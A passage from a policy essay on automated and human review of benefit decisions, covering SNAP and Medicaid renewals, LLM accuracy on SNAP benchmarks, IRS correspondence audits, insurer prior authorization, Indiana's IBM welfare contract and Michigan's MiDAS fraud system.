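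Caseworkers also differ in how readily they approve applicants. Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, measured the effect of these differences using the near-random assignment of SNAP applicants to caseworkers. Moving to a caseworker one standard deviation more inclined to approve raised the chance of approval by about 1 percentage point. The effect is small, but an applicant should not gain or lose food aid because of which caseworker they were assigned.

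Software could remove this kind of luck, but not necessarily prejudice or intrusion. A programmer could have coded Alabama's rule. The Dutch system that compared water use with the number of registered residents was used to look for much the same thing as the officials' home searches, without a visit.

Automatic renewal is a better example of what poor people can gain. American states must try to renew Medicaid coverage from information they already hold, without contacting the recipient. If the data confirm that she still qualifies, she keeps her insurance and has no form to complete. Otherwise, the state sends her a form with the known details filled in, according to *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations*, a summary by NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies. When states rechecked Medicaid eligibility after the pandemic, some used federal waivers to renew coverage for people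 who already qualified for SNAP.

Nobody reviews these renewals, and few recipients would want anyone to. Automating only approvals is attractive because it removes an opportunity for a procedural denial, and a failed match leads to a question rather than a refusal.

The benefit will matter more from January 2027, when many adults on Medicaid will face renewal every six months instead of every year. Children, pregnant women and people who qualify because of a disability are among those exempt, according to the National Association of Counties' *CMS issues guidance on six-month Medicaid renewals*. If software could renew 60 percent of people at each check, and success at one check were independent of success at the next, only 36 percent would get through a year without a form. Many adults will also have to show that they meet new work or community engagement requirements. The 2025 law behind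 these changes also delays for ten years the enforcement of many rules meant to simplify enrolment, as KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* explains.

People with steady wages and complete records are the easiest to renew automatically. Someone paid in cash, or whose hours change every week, is more likely to be sent a renewal form. Automation can therefore free staff to help people who can't be renewed automatically, but only if the agency keeps those staff.

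### Whether stronger models weaken the case for review

Huq wrote before the language models of 2026, which can read a case file and discuss it with a claimant. Propel, a company that works on SNAP, tested about 45 models on a complex question about the programme's asset limits. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino reports large improvements over time, but only on that one question.

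A broader test is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which has 459 SNAP scenarios and grading criteria that policy experts checked. In June 2026 the best model scored 68.1 percent. By October 12, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.93 percent, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64 percent. In the June analysis, models were weak on local office procedures and some recent rule changes. They averaged about 41 percent on fraud questions and on denial questions, but there were only six questions about fraud and three about denials.

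These scores measure advice to claimants, not official decisions made with access to the case file. They also can't be compared with the 10.62 percent SNAP error rate, which measures dollars rather than answers. A model that gives incomplete advice in a quarter of difficult scenarios might do better or worse when applying one state's rules to a complete file. Still, the results don't justify letting a general-purpose model deny benefits on its own.

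Human accuracy is also a concern. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Those working alone averaged 49 percent. Others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 percent. When the chatbot was right at least 96 percent of the time, caseworkers averaged 76 percent, 27 points more than those working alone. They would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

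On the questions where the researchers could make the comparison, wrong chatbot suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by 18 points, and on easy questions they cut it by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot were almost uncorrelated with its quality (0.04). This supports Green's claim that people struggle to judge software, and also the case for relying on software once it is accurate enough.

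A reviewer improves on a tool only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a tool gets 95 of 100 cases right. If she corrects four of its five errors but overturns five right answers, she leaves six errors instead of five. If the tool gets 99 right, she can correct only one error, and a single mistaken override cancels that gain. As tools improve, reviewers who only reread the same file will find it harder to improve the results.

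But the caseworkers in the experiment could not look up the rules or speak to a claimant, and they typically spent well under a minute on a question. They were also nonprofit staff who help with many programmes, not the government workers who decide SNAP claims. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a reviewer with time to find a missing fact would perform. Vals AI's own results suggest that such facts matter a lot. Letting models ask follow-up questions raised their average score by about 24.5 points, while web search alone added about 4.5. Vals AI notes that a well-conducted interview is the best-known way to improve SNAP accuracy, although compulsory interviews can cause eligible people to lose their benefits.

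Software can ask questions too, so this does not prove that the interviewer must be human. A person may still be needed to make an exception, to contact an employer who won't deal with a chatbot, or to accept evidence that the rules don't cover. Better models weaken the case for having people approve routine outputs much more than they weaken the case for giving someone who disputes a refusal access to a person who can change it.

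### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much extra weight to give a poor household's loss. Much of it, though, depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- Do poor people get less review than better-off people when the same amount is at stake? The critics of automation expect that they do. If the gap disappears once the sums are equal, agencies are rationing by money, which may still be unfair but has a different remedy.
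- How often are adverse decisions wrong before anyone reviews them, and what do the errors cost the household? Rationing by stakes looks sensible if errors are rare and cheap to put right, and much less so if a month without payment leads to eviction.
- Do reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and does the answer change when they can speak to the claimant? The critics are counting on a yes. Green would make agencies prove it before they rely on review.
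- Do agencies keep bad tools longer because they can point to a human in the loop? If they don't, Green's charge that oversight legitimises flawed software loses much of its force.
- Is the software more accurate and less intrusive than the caseworkers it replaces, including for people with irregular incomes or faulty records? Huq's case depends on the comparison, and an average could hide the people who do worst.
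- Can someone with a good case reach a person with the power to help before the money runs out? If most people can, agencies could safely leave more routine decisions to software. If few can, a right to ask for review afterwards will mainly help those with the time, knowledge and support to use it.

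## Whether review differs by income: tax audits and health insurance

Tax audits and private health insurance in the United States both cover poorer and richer people, and figures are published for each. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns at every level of income, some by letter and some in person. Private health insurers decide which treatments to pay for in plans for people with low incomes, older people and the general public. Because poor and rich people file different tax returns and have different kinds of insurance, the figures can't isolate whether poverty itself makes a person less likely to get human review, but they do rule out some simpler versions of that claim.

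### How an audit can close without an examiner

The IRS conducts most audits of individuals as correspondence audits, by mail and without assigning a single examiner to the taxpayer. For people on low incomes, these audits often concern the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-wage workers paid through the tax system. Workers claim the credit on their tax returns, with no caseworker deciding who is eligible, and the IRS questions some of the claims.

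Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, describe how an EITC correspondence audit starts. Software checks each return that claims the credit for a child against outside records and the person's earlier returns. If something looks wrong, the return gets a risk score, which the IRS uses in choosing whom to audit. A taxpayer chosen for audit receives an automatically generated letter asking for evidence, such as a birth certificate to prove that the child is related to her or school records to prove that the child lives with her. The IRS holds her refund until the audit ends.

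She has 30 days to answer. If she sends nothing, software called the Automated Correspondence Examination system moves the case to the next step, a second letter that proposes to cut or remove the credit and gives her another 30 days. The third letter is a notice of deficiency, which allows her to take the dispute to the US Tax Court. If she does not, the IRS makes the change and closes the case 105 days later, about 165 days after the first letter. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2022), an independent organisation inside the IRS, no examiner takes part at any point unless the taxpayer replies in writing, though the IRS says that a phone call also counts as a reply. A refusal made this way is a solely automated decision, and it may cost the taxpayer several thousand dollars.

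If she does reply, a person reads her documents, though perhaps a different person each time. The IRS argues that this suits both taxpayers and the agency because the audits cover one issue in one year, nobody has to take a day off work for a meeting, and any available examiner can help a caller. The agency also has few examiners. In fiscal 2019, 1,094 of them handled 559,369 correspondence audits, about 510 each, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution*.

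When a taxpayer doesn't respond, examiners must do more to reach her in an in-person audit than in a correspondence audit. In an in-person audit, the examiner has to find out why she hasn't responded and try other ways of reaching her, including the telephone. If a letter comes back undelivered, the examiner can search outside databases, ask the Postal Service for a new address and contact people who may know her. Examiners in correspondence audits don't have to call, and they may look for a new address only in the IRS's own records.

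### The 2019 figures

The best-known statistics on these audits come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service and cover fiscal 2019, before the pandemic and the recent staff cuts. That year, 53 percent of the individuals whose audits the IRS closed had incomes below $50,000. The IRS conducted 92 percent of the audits in this group by mail, and staff spent an average of about two hours on each. Audits at an IRS office took 11 hours, and field audits, usually at the taxpayer's home or business, took 41. More than half of the low-income taxpayers had used a professional to prepare their returns, but only 3 percent of those audited by mail had a professional represent them in the audit.

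All three averages are for returns below $50,000, so they can't be used to compare the hours the IRS spends on poor people with the hours it spends on millionaires. Among these low-income taxpayers, the IRS spends about 20 times as much staff time on a case that goes to a field examiner as on one handled by post. Some of that difference must be because the field cases are harder.

The IRS closed 35 percent of audits of people with incomes below $50,000, or roughly 126,000 audits, without any response from the taxpayer, compared with 20 percent for people with higher incomes. Undelivered mail was also more common in the lower-income group, whose members move more often. Low-income people were therefore more likely both to be audited by mail and to have the audit end without an examiner's involvement.

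Some may have had nothing to say because they knew their claim was wrong. But in a 2007 survey of people audited over the credit, more than a quarter said they had not understood from the first letter that they were being audited, and more than 70 percent found the letter hard to follow. A former National Taxpayer Advocate recalls the survey on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing.

### Audits by income in 2025

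More recent data allow a comparison with middle-income people. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* reports how many audits the IRS closed in fiscal 2025, by income and type. The percentages and averages below are calculated from those counts and exclude returns with no positive income.

| Income on the return | Audits closed | By post | In person | Average extra tax proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
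| $1 to $50,000 | 216,189 | 97 percent | 3 percent | $13,400 |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | 66,795 | 86 percent | 14 percent | $19,800 |
| $200,000 to $1 million | 58,025 | 84 percent | 16 percent | $15,200 |
| $1 million to $5 million | 14,913 | 62 percent | 38 percent | $44,200 |
| $5 million or more | 7,801 | 10 percent | 90 percent | $190,800 |

In-person audits are the norm only for people with incomes above $5 million. A surgeon who earns $400,000 and is audited will probably be audited by mail, as a cleaner would. The widest gap is therefore between the very rich and everyone else. This supports O'Neil's contrast between the privileged and the masses more than it supports a claim about poverty.

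The gap is smaller lower down the income scale, where an audited taxpayer in the $50,000 to $200,000 group is about four and a half times as likely to have an in-person audit as one below $50,000. The amount of money involved doesn't obviously explain this. The IRS proposed about as much extra tax, on average, for people below $50,000 as for people between $200,000 and $1 million, yet the richer group was five times as likely to meet an examiner. The poorer group's average, $13,400, is more than a quarter of a year's income for anyone in that group. If the IRS assigned examiners by the amount of tax at stake, these two groups should have more similar rates of in-person audits, and if it assigned them by hardship, the poorer group should have the higher rate.

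This is suggestive at best, because the proposed tax is a result of the audit, so the IRS did not know the amount when it chose whether to audit by letter or in a meeting. An examiner who spends 41 hours on a return may also find more just by looking longer.

The complexity of a case explains the difference better than the taxpayer's income does. An examiner may need to go through a business owner's books in person, while a claim for a credit can depend on two or three documents. In fiscal 2025 the IRS audited about 94,000 returns because of a claim for the earned income tax credit, 99 percent of them by post. It might also use the post to audit a rich person's single doubtful deduction. The IRS Data Book does not break audits down by the issue in dispute, so nobody can use it to compare rich and poor taxpayers with equally simple problems.

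The Taxpayer Advocate Service disputes that the poorer taxpayers' problems are simple. Whether a child counts for the credit depends on her age, her relationship to the claimant and where she lived during the year. The official guide to the credit is 38 pages long. Low-income children more often live with grandparents, with a parent's unmarried partner or in two homes. Even a short return can depend on facts that are difficult to prove by mail.

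I think a simple return is a good reason to start an audit with a letter, but not to stop there if the taxpayer can't be reached, since a simple return doesn't make her harder to find. The IRS chooses to make more effort to trace people in field audits, and the poorest taxpayers get the least of that effort because they have the fewest field audits.

A little more effort would not cost much either. Correspondence examiners cost about $25 an hour in 2019, so fifteen minutes of trying to reach someone would have cost about $6. The average credit among the wage earners whom Guyton and colleagues studied was about $3,500. If more than about one attempt in 560 saved a valid claim, claimants would gain more than the IRS spent, not counting staff time spent on replies. Many people ignore calls from unknown numbers, though, and IRS staff cannot leave a message with tax details unless the taxpayer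 has agreed beforehand. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's remedy was a box on the tax return where people could give that permission.

### Whether an in-person audit is an advantage

An in-person audit is still an investigation, and many millionaires would rather be audited by letter. Millionaires are also much more likely than poor people to be audited at all. For tax year 2021, the latest year for which the normal three-year limit on audits has passed, the IRS had examined 6.6 percent of returns with incomes of $10 million or more, about 0.4 percent of those below $50,000, and 0.16 percent of those between $50,000 and $200,000. Poor people were thus more than twice as likely to be audited as middle-income people.

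The better measure of advantage is whether a taxpayer can get her side heard, and audit results give a rough idea of that. Among closed audits of 2021 returns, the IRS made no change in 43 percent of those for incomes above $10 million, compared with 14 percent for incomes below $50,000 and 11 percent for incomes between $50,000 and $200,000. Some audits of the richest taxpayers were still open, but even if all of them ended in a change, the unchanged share for that group would be 34 percent.

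The rich may do better because they have good advisers, or because the IRS selects their returns less accurately. A low share of audits ending without a change would normally suggest accurate selection. But if people who don't respond lose automatically, the groups that respond least will seem to have made the most mistakes. The figures don't show poor people doing worse than middle-income people, since slightly more of poor people's audits ended without a change.

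The IRS's audit and collection workforce fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to a Treasury inspector general's report covered in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The IRS started about a quarter fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, and about a fifth fewer of everyone else, according to the tax site Taxgirl (2026). The extra tax it proposed after field audits had fallen since 2023, while the amount from correspondence audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025.

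### What correspondence audits do to claimants

Guyton and colleagues studied how audits affect the people audited. Some of the researchers worked at the IRS and the Treasury, and the team had access to tax records and to the variables the IRS uses to select returns. They examined returns from 2008 to 2017 that software had flagged for a possible problem with the Earned Income Tax Credit. The IRS nearly always audits the returns with the highest scores, but chance plays some part in which low- and middle-scoring returns it audits. The team used that element of chance to compare about 510,000 people who were audited by mail with about 980,000 similar people who were not.

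The audited people were poor, with an average income between $14,000 and $17,000. They claimed an average credit of between $3,500 and $4,200, and more than 90 percent of them lost the entire credit. By far the two largest groups were people who never answered and people who sent something but not enough.

| Result of the audit | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Letter undelivered, credit refused | 11 percent |
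| No reply, credit refused | 42 to 43 percent |
| Reply insufficient, credit refused | 22 to 24 percent |
| Taxpayer agreed to the refusal | 14 to 16 percent |
| Credit allowed in full | 8 to 9 percent |

The ranges cover two groups, people with self-employment income and people without it. A few cases ended in other ways.

The following year, about 65 percent of the comparison group claimed the credit again. Being audited reduced that share by about 30 percentage points. The gap then narrowed, mostly because people in the comparison group stopped claiming too, perhaps as their children grew up. Over seven years, the audited people received an average of $5,200 less in refunds if they were self-employed and $7,000 less if they were not. Some relatives or ex-partners may have claimed the same children instead, but this offset only about a third of the fall in claims.

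Whether this is good or bad depends on how many of the claims were valid, which the study could not determine. One reason to suspect that some were not is that fewer than half of the people who reported only wages had a wage form from an employer on record. On the other hand, even people who proved their claim and received the credit were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to claim it the following year, which could mean that the audit frightened off people who were entitled to it. That result is weak evidence, because people who won their audits may differ from the rest in other ways, and in the study's wider sample the drop was close to zero for the self-employed, while wage earners were more likely to claim.

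The study also compares an audit by post with no audit, but the question here is what an examiner would have changed. Evidence on that is mixed. About 15,000 low-income people asked the Taxpayer Advocate Service for help with audits of the credit in fiscal 2019, and others came with related problems. Each got a named case advocate, and 67 percent obtained some or all of what they wanted. A 2012 study, which Procedurally Taxing also describes, looked at people who lost the credit in a correspondence audit, went to the Tax Court and had the IRS's lawyers concede in full. They had contacted the IRS an average of five times during the audit. In most of these cases the taxpayer eventually produced documents that satisfied the IRS, and in about a fifth of those, the documents included some that an auditor had earlier rejected. The more common difficulty, then, was finding out what to send.

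Both groups include only people who persisted, and everyone in the second group won. Their cases prove that correspondence audits take money from some people entitled to it, but not that this happens often. Tables in Guyton and colleagues show that between 2008 and 2016, face-to-face audits of returns with the credit left about 7 to 11 percent of them unchanged each year, and so did correspondence audits. If meeting an examiner saved many valid claims, the face-to-face figure ought to be higher. But the IRS does not assign returns to the two kinds of audit at random. If it keeps the most doubtful returns for face-to-face audits, the average could hide the examiner's help.

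### Who gets through on the telephone

For most people in a correspondence audit, the telephone is the only way to talk to someone. In fiscal 2019, examiners answered 36 percent of calls to the audit line mainly for the credit and similar claims, and 51 percent of calls to the line for small businesses and the self-employed. The same staff conducted the audits and took the calls, and the division responsible for the credit assigned 4 percent of their time to the phones. The Taxpayer Advocate Service estimated that increasing staff by about 6 percent on the first line and 3 percent on the second would bring service to a more acceptable level.

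The IRS has since lost far more employees than that. Its workforce fell by 27 percent, from about 102,000 before the 2025 filing season to 74,000 at the start of the 2026 season, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (June 2026). Most taxpayers hardly noticed, because software processed their returns and paid their refunds without trouble, but those who needed help from a person had a much harder time.

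| Telephone line, 2026 filing season | Calls | Reached a person | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who owe tax they cannot pay in full | 3.4 million | 31 percent | 45 minutes |
| People who must prove their identity to release a refund | 2.4 million | 19 percent | 20 minutes |
| Tax professionals | 1.0 million | 72 percent | 8 minutes |

The line in the last row is the nearest thing in the tax system to a faster queue for people with money, because taxpayers who can't buy access directly can hire a professional who has it. Only 3 percent of low-income people in correspondence audits had a representative in 2019, so few of them would have benefited. However, the IRS does not publish callers' incomes, and some professionals represent poor clients for free through legal clinics. Callers on the first two lines are not all poor either, since software may flag anyone's return for suspected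 identity theft.

The low answer rates were partly deliberate. Many IRS employees handle both calls and letters, and during the 2023 filing season, when the agency aimed for short queues, they spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calculated that they could have closed more than 1.5 million other cases in that time, and it recommended moving staff from phones to paperwork. The change helped people whose letters had sat unread for months but hurt those calling with questions about frozen refunds. The answer rate is therefore a better measure of how hard it is to ask the IRS for help than of how much work its employees do for people.

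### Denials and appeals in health insurance

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Private insurers make these decisions in two programmes with very different members. In Medicaid managed care, states pay insurers to provide Medicaid coverage. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

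In 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that managed care plans in Medicaid, the programme for poor people, had denied 12.5 percent of prior authorization requests in 2019, more than twice the 5.7 percent in Medicare Advantage. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but Medicaid patients have no automatic external review of the medical decision.

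New federal rules have since required insurers to publish their own figures, and the comparison has become less clear. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles 2025 results from 14 large insurers. It adds a third group, the plans that individuals buy on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. Most people who buy these plans earn too much to qualify for Medicaid.

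| | Medicaid managed care | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests denied | 14 percent | 12 percent | 18 percent |
| Urgent requests denied | 12 percent | 10 percent | 16 percent |
| Appealed denials overturned | 47 percent | 67 percent | 43 percent |
| Automatic external review | No | Yes | No |

The gap in denial rates between Medicaid and Medicare Advantage is now two percentage points, down from almost seven in 2019. The two studies did not cover the same plans, so part of the change may come from their methods, but the 2019 ratio is clearly out of date.

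Marketplace plans are stronger evidence against the claim. Medicaid patients do not fare worst, although they should if insurers denied care more readily to poorer people. Within UnitedHealth, the denial rate for ordinary requests was 11 percent in Medicaid, 17 percent in Medicare Advantage and 21 percent on the marketplace. Denial rates also differed much more between companies than between markets. In Medicaid alone, they ranged from 2 percent at L.A. Care to 23 percent at Independence Health Group.

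None of this shows that Medicaid patients get fairer treatment. KFF warns that the three groups differ in how sick they are and which services they need. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services and nearly always grants it will have a low denial rate, however it handles difficult cases. Medicare enrollment is also an unreliable sign of wealth, because people qualify through age or disability, and many have little money.

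Programme design seems to explain the results of appeals better than income does. The two markets without automatic external review overturned similar shares of appealed denials, even though one serves poorer people than the other. Medicare Advantage, which has automatic external review, overturned a far larger share. The inspector general's office has suggested that plans look harder at a first appeal when they know an outsider will check the result. The Medicare Advantage figure may also be higher partly because it includes cases the outside reviewer reversed, since federal guidance tells insurers to count every level of appeal together. Congress and regulators built the extra review into the programme, so patients receive it whatever their income and without having to pursue a further appeal.

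But appeals are rare in all three markets, so even a large difference in success rates affects few people. Suppose that Medicaid patients make 10,000 requests, plans deny 1,400 of them, and patients appeal one denial in ten. This appeal rate is invented, because the rules do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they receive. At the current success rate, 66 of the 140 appeals succeed. If plans overturned denials as often as in Medicare Advantage, 28 more patients would get their treatment. If instead twice as many patients appealed, and the extra appeals succeeded as often as the rest, 66 more would. Either way, most of the 1,400 denials would still leave patients without treatment unless their doctors tried another route.

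High success rates on appeal are also ambiguous, because an overturned denial may have been wrong from the start, or the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. In the second case, a reviewer who asks for the missing document helps, but so would software that prompted the doctor for it before denying the request.

Denial rates measure human review only indirectly. The published figures do not separate decisions by software from decisions by a doctor or nurse. Insurers typically answered ordinary requests within about a day in 2025, which KFF thinks probably reflects, at least partly, their growing use of AI and electronic systems. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of such technology, but it would not cover Medicaid, so the two programmes still could not be compared on this measure.

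A proper test would compare requests for the same treatment, at the same insurer and under the same rules, from households with different incomes. It would record who or what made each decision, how many patients appealed and how long they waited. The company-wide percentages that insurers now publish are too broad for that comparison. They also leave out most of the best-paid patients, many of whom have insurance through an employer. Most workers with job-based insurance are in plans that private employers fund themselves, and those plans publish no prior authorization data. Regulators can get closer to this test by requiring more detailed data. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers in its private market report figures for each type of service, and it then banned prior authorization for many services, including physical therapy.

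## What happened when caseworkers were removed: Indiana, Michigan and Australia

Governments that removed caseworkers from a benefits process unintentionally provided better evidence of what human attention achieves than comparisons between income groups, which can only show who gets it. If results got worse afterwards, the caseworkers had probably been doing something useful, and the kind of damage suggests what that was.

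Caseworkers helped people through the process, for example by telling a claimant which document was missing, and they reviewed doubtful cases before the agency acted. But they also followed the agency's rules, and a bad rule can produce bad decisions whether a person or a program applies it. In Michigan and Australia, some of the harm would probably have happened even if the caseworkers had stayed.

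### Indiana: a queue instead of a caseworker

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernise a welfare system that he considered wasteful and open to fraud. State officials worried that caseworkers' personal relationships with recipients made fraud easier, and one caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000. The state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

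Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that a local caseworker in Indiana had previously been responsible for a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. Under IBM, people applied online or by telephone, a computer queued each task, and claimants spoke to a different operator on every call. The state still made the final decision on eligibility. Indiana therefore kept people in the process, but claimants mainly lost help from someone who knew their case.

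Claimants needed that help more than before, because IBM wanted every record in electronic form and they had to send in documents that the local office already held on paper. A single missing document could be enough for a denial. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notices did not explain the mistake. Some call-centre workers recommended denials early to make their own processing times look better. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain but still lost her Medicaid, and later her food aid.

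IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 and decided to end the contract that December. The other 33 counties kept their caseworkers throughout, which gave Wu and Meyer a comparison group. They linked records on nearly 3 million recipients to tax data and left out the two most populous counties, which had never switched and were unlike the rest.

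The method, difference-in-differences, compares how enrolment changed in the two groups of counties. A comparison is needed because the 2008 recession was pushing enrolment up everywhere. For example, if food-aid enrolment rose by 10 percent in the counties that kept caseworkers and fell by 6.5 percent in the IBM counties, the IBM counties would have 93.5 recipients for every 110 expected without IBM, a shortfall of 15 percent. The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without IBM. That seems reasonable, since their food-aid enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years, and there was no significant gap in Social Security or Medicare enrolment, which IBM did not handle.

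| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF, cash aid for poor families with children | 6 months | Down 24 percent | None |
| SNAP, food aid | 6 to 12 months | Down 15 percent | Down 3 percent, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid, health insurance | 12 months | Down 4 percent | Down 2 percent |

The Medicaid estimate is the least certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for the possibility that counties in the same wave shared other influences.

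The programmes that required the most frequent proof of eligibility lost the most recipients. TANF recipients were poorer on average and might have been less able to cope, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the switch. Over the next three years, IBM's system reduced this group's TANF enrolment by 11.5 percent and its SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, and hardly affected its Medicaid enrolment. Since the same people were dealing with the same call centres, the difference must come mostly from the programmes' own procedures, and each extra renewal was another chance for a procedural denial.

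### Who dropped out

An agency could defend an awkward application process by arguing that it discourages people who don't much need the benefit. In Indiana this was partly true of new applicants. People who joined SNAP in the IBM counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower, and disability rates 6.7 percent higher, than Wu and Meyer would have expected without the change. So better-off applicants were more likely to give up or fail.

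At renewal the opposite happened. The people who left SNAP in the IBM counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than expected, were more likely to have a disability, and had been receiving food aid for longer. Wu and Meyer attribute this to differences between the people at each stage. Someone in brief difficulty may apply once and decide it isn't worth the trouble, while people who come up for renewal repeatedly mostly have lasting problems, and some of them find paperwork very hard.

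These effects partly cancel out in the total. The remaining SNAP recipients were slightly poorer on average than before, so an official who looked only at the whole caseload could have concluded that the new system targeted aid better. Overpayments also fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country, and some of the people who dropped off the rolls were probably ineligible. But these figures don't count wrongful refusals, and they would have improved even if the state had cut off many people by mistake.

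We cannot tell from the study how many of the missing recipients were entitled to aid. We also cannot separate the effect of losing a personal caseworker from the effects of lost documents and unanswered calls, which a better-run call centre might have avoided. Indiana is good evidence that removing caseworkers in this way did harm, but weaker evidence about remote services in general.

Closures of Social Security offices show what happens when people lose assistance but little human review. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits, but others make the medical decisions and remain in place after a closure. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found that after an office closed, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10 percent and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16 percent.

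The closures reduced awards by a larger percentage than applications, so they did more than discourage weak applications. In an area that normally produces 1,000 applications and 500 awards, a closure with average effects would cut applications to 900 and awards to 420, lowering the success rate from 50 to about 47 percent. Either strong applicants were more likely to give up, or people who applied without help made a worse case for themselves. The falls were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Crowding at the neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey, which suggests that an agency can do similar damage by understaffing the offices it keeps open.

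### Michigan: a finding of fraud from a mismatch

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could find a claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any staff member looking at the case.

MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported. Claimants reported their earnings by the week, but many employers' figures covered a whole quarter, and the agency spread those earnings evenly across it. For example, a claimant might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay would come to $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed, although she earned nothing in those weeks.

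A mismatch led MiDAS to send the claimant a questionnaire. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision, describes what happened next according to people who sued after the agency accused them. The questionnaire went to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. Claimants had ten days to respond. If they missed the deadline, or the software found their answers unsatisfactory, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could collect the money from their wages and tax refunds.

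Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of intent. The state auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until near the end. A caseworker with both sets of figures could have added up each two-week period and seen that the totals agreed.

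### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure for MiDAS, an error rate of 93 percent. The figure comes from the first batch of cases the agency rechecked. Of 22,427 fraud findings, 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

At that time the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) put the total at about 50,000 cases and 40,000 people. The final count in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) was higher, at 49,910 people, some with more than one case. Nearly 5,000 cases had already gone through appeals, and staff rechecked the other 62,784. Software alone had decided most of these, but MiDAS had started more than a third and then passed them to an investigator. Gilman's figure of more than 40,000 people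 accused without human involvement is therefore close to the number of software-only cases, and the number of people in those cases was probably somewhat lower.

The final review gives separate results for the two groups, making it one of the few sources that allow a comparison of adverse decisions made with and without a person in the same programme at the same time.

| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
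|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85 percent | 44 percent |
| Number reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be wrong, but 44 percent of them were still wrong, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The comparison supports involving a person, but it also shows how little protection that can give.

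The investigators may not account for the whole gap, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them. They may have received cases with more evidence, or cases in which the claimant had replied, and those findings might have held up better even without an investigator.

The table may also understate what investigators achieved, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so left out any flag that an investigator dropped. Suppose that the flags sent to investigators were as bad as the others, with 85 of every 100 wrong, and that investigators confirmed all 15 of the right ones. For 44 percent of their findings to be wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 wrong flags and cleared the other 73. But if the flags they received were more accurate to begin with, they may have cleared none. The agency would have to publish the number of dropped flags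 to show which happened.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for reversals in the cases that involved staff. It covers the first 14,454 of these cases, and the agency reversed 47.5 percent of them.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72 percent |
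| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15 percent |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5 percent |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5 percent |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5 percent |

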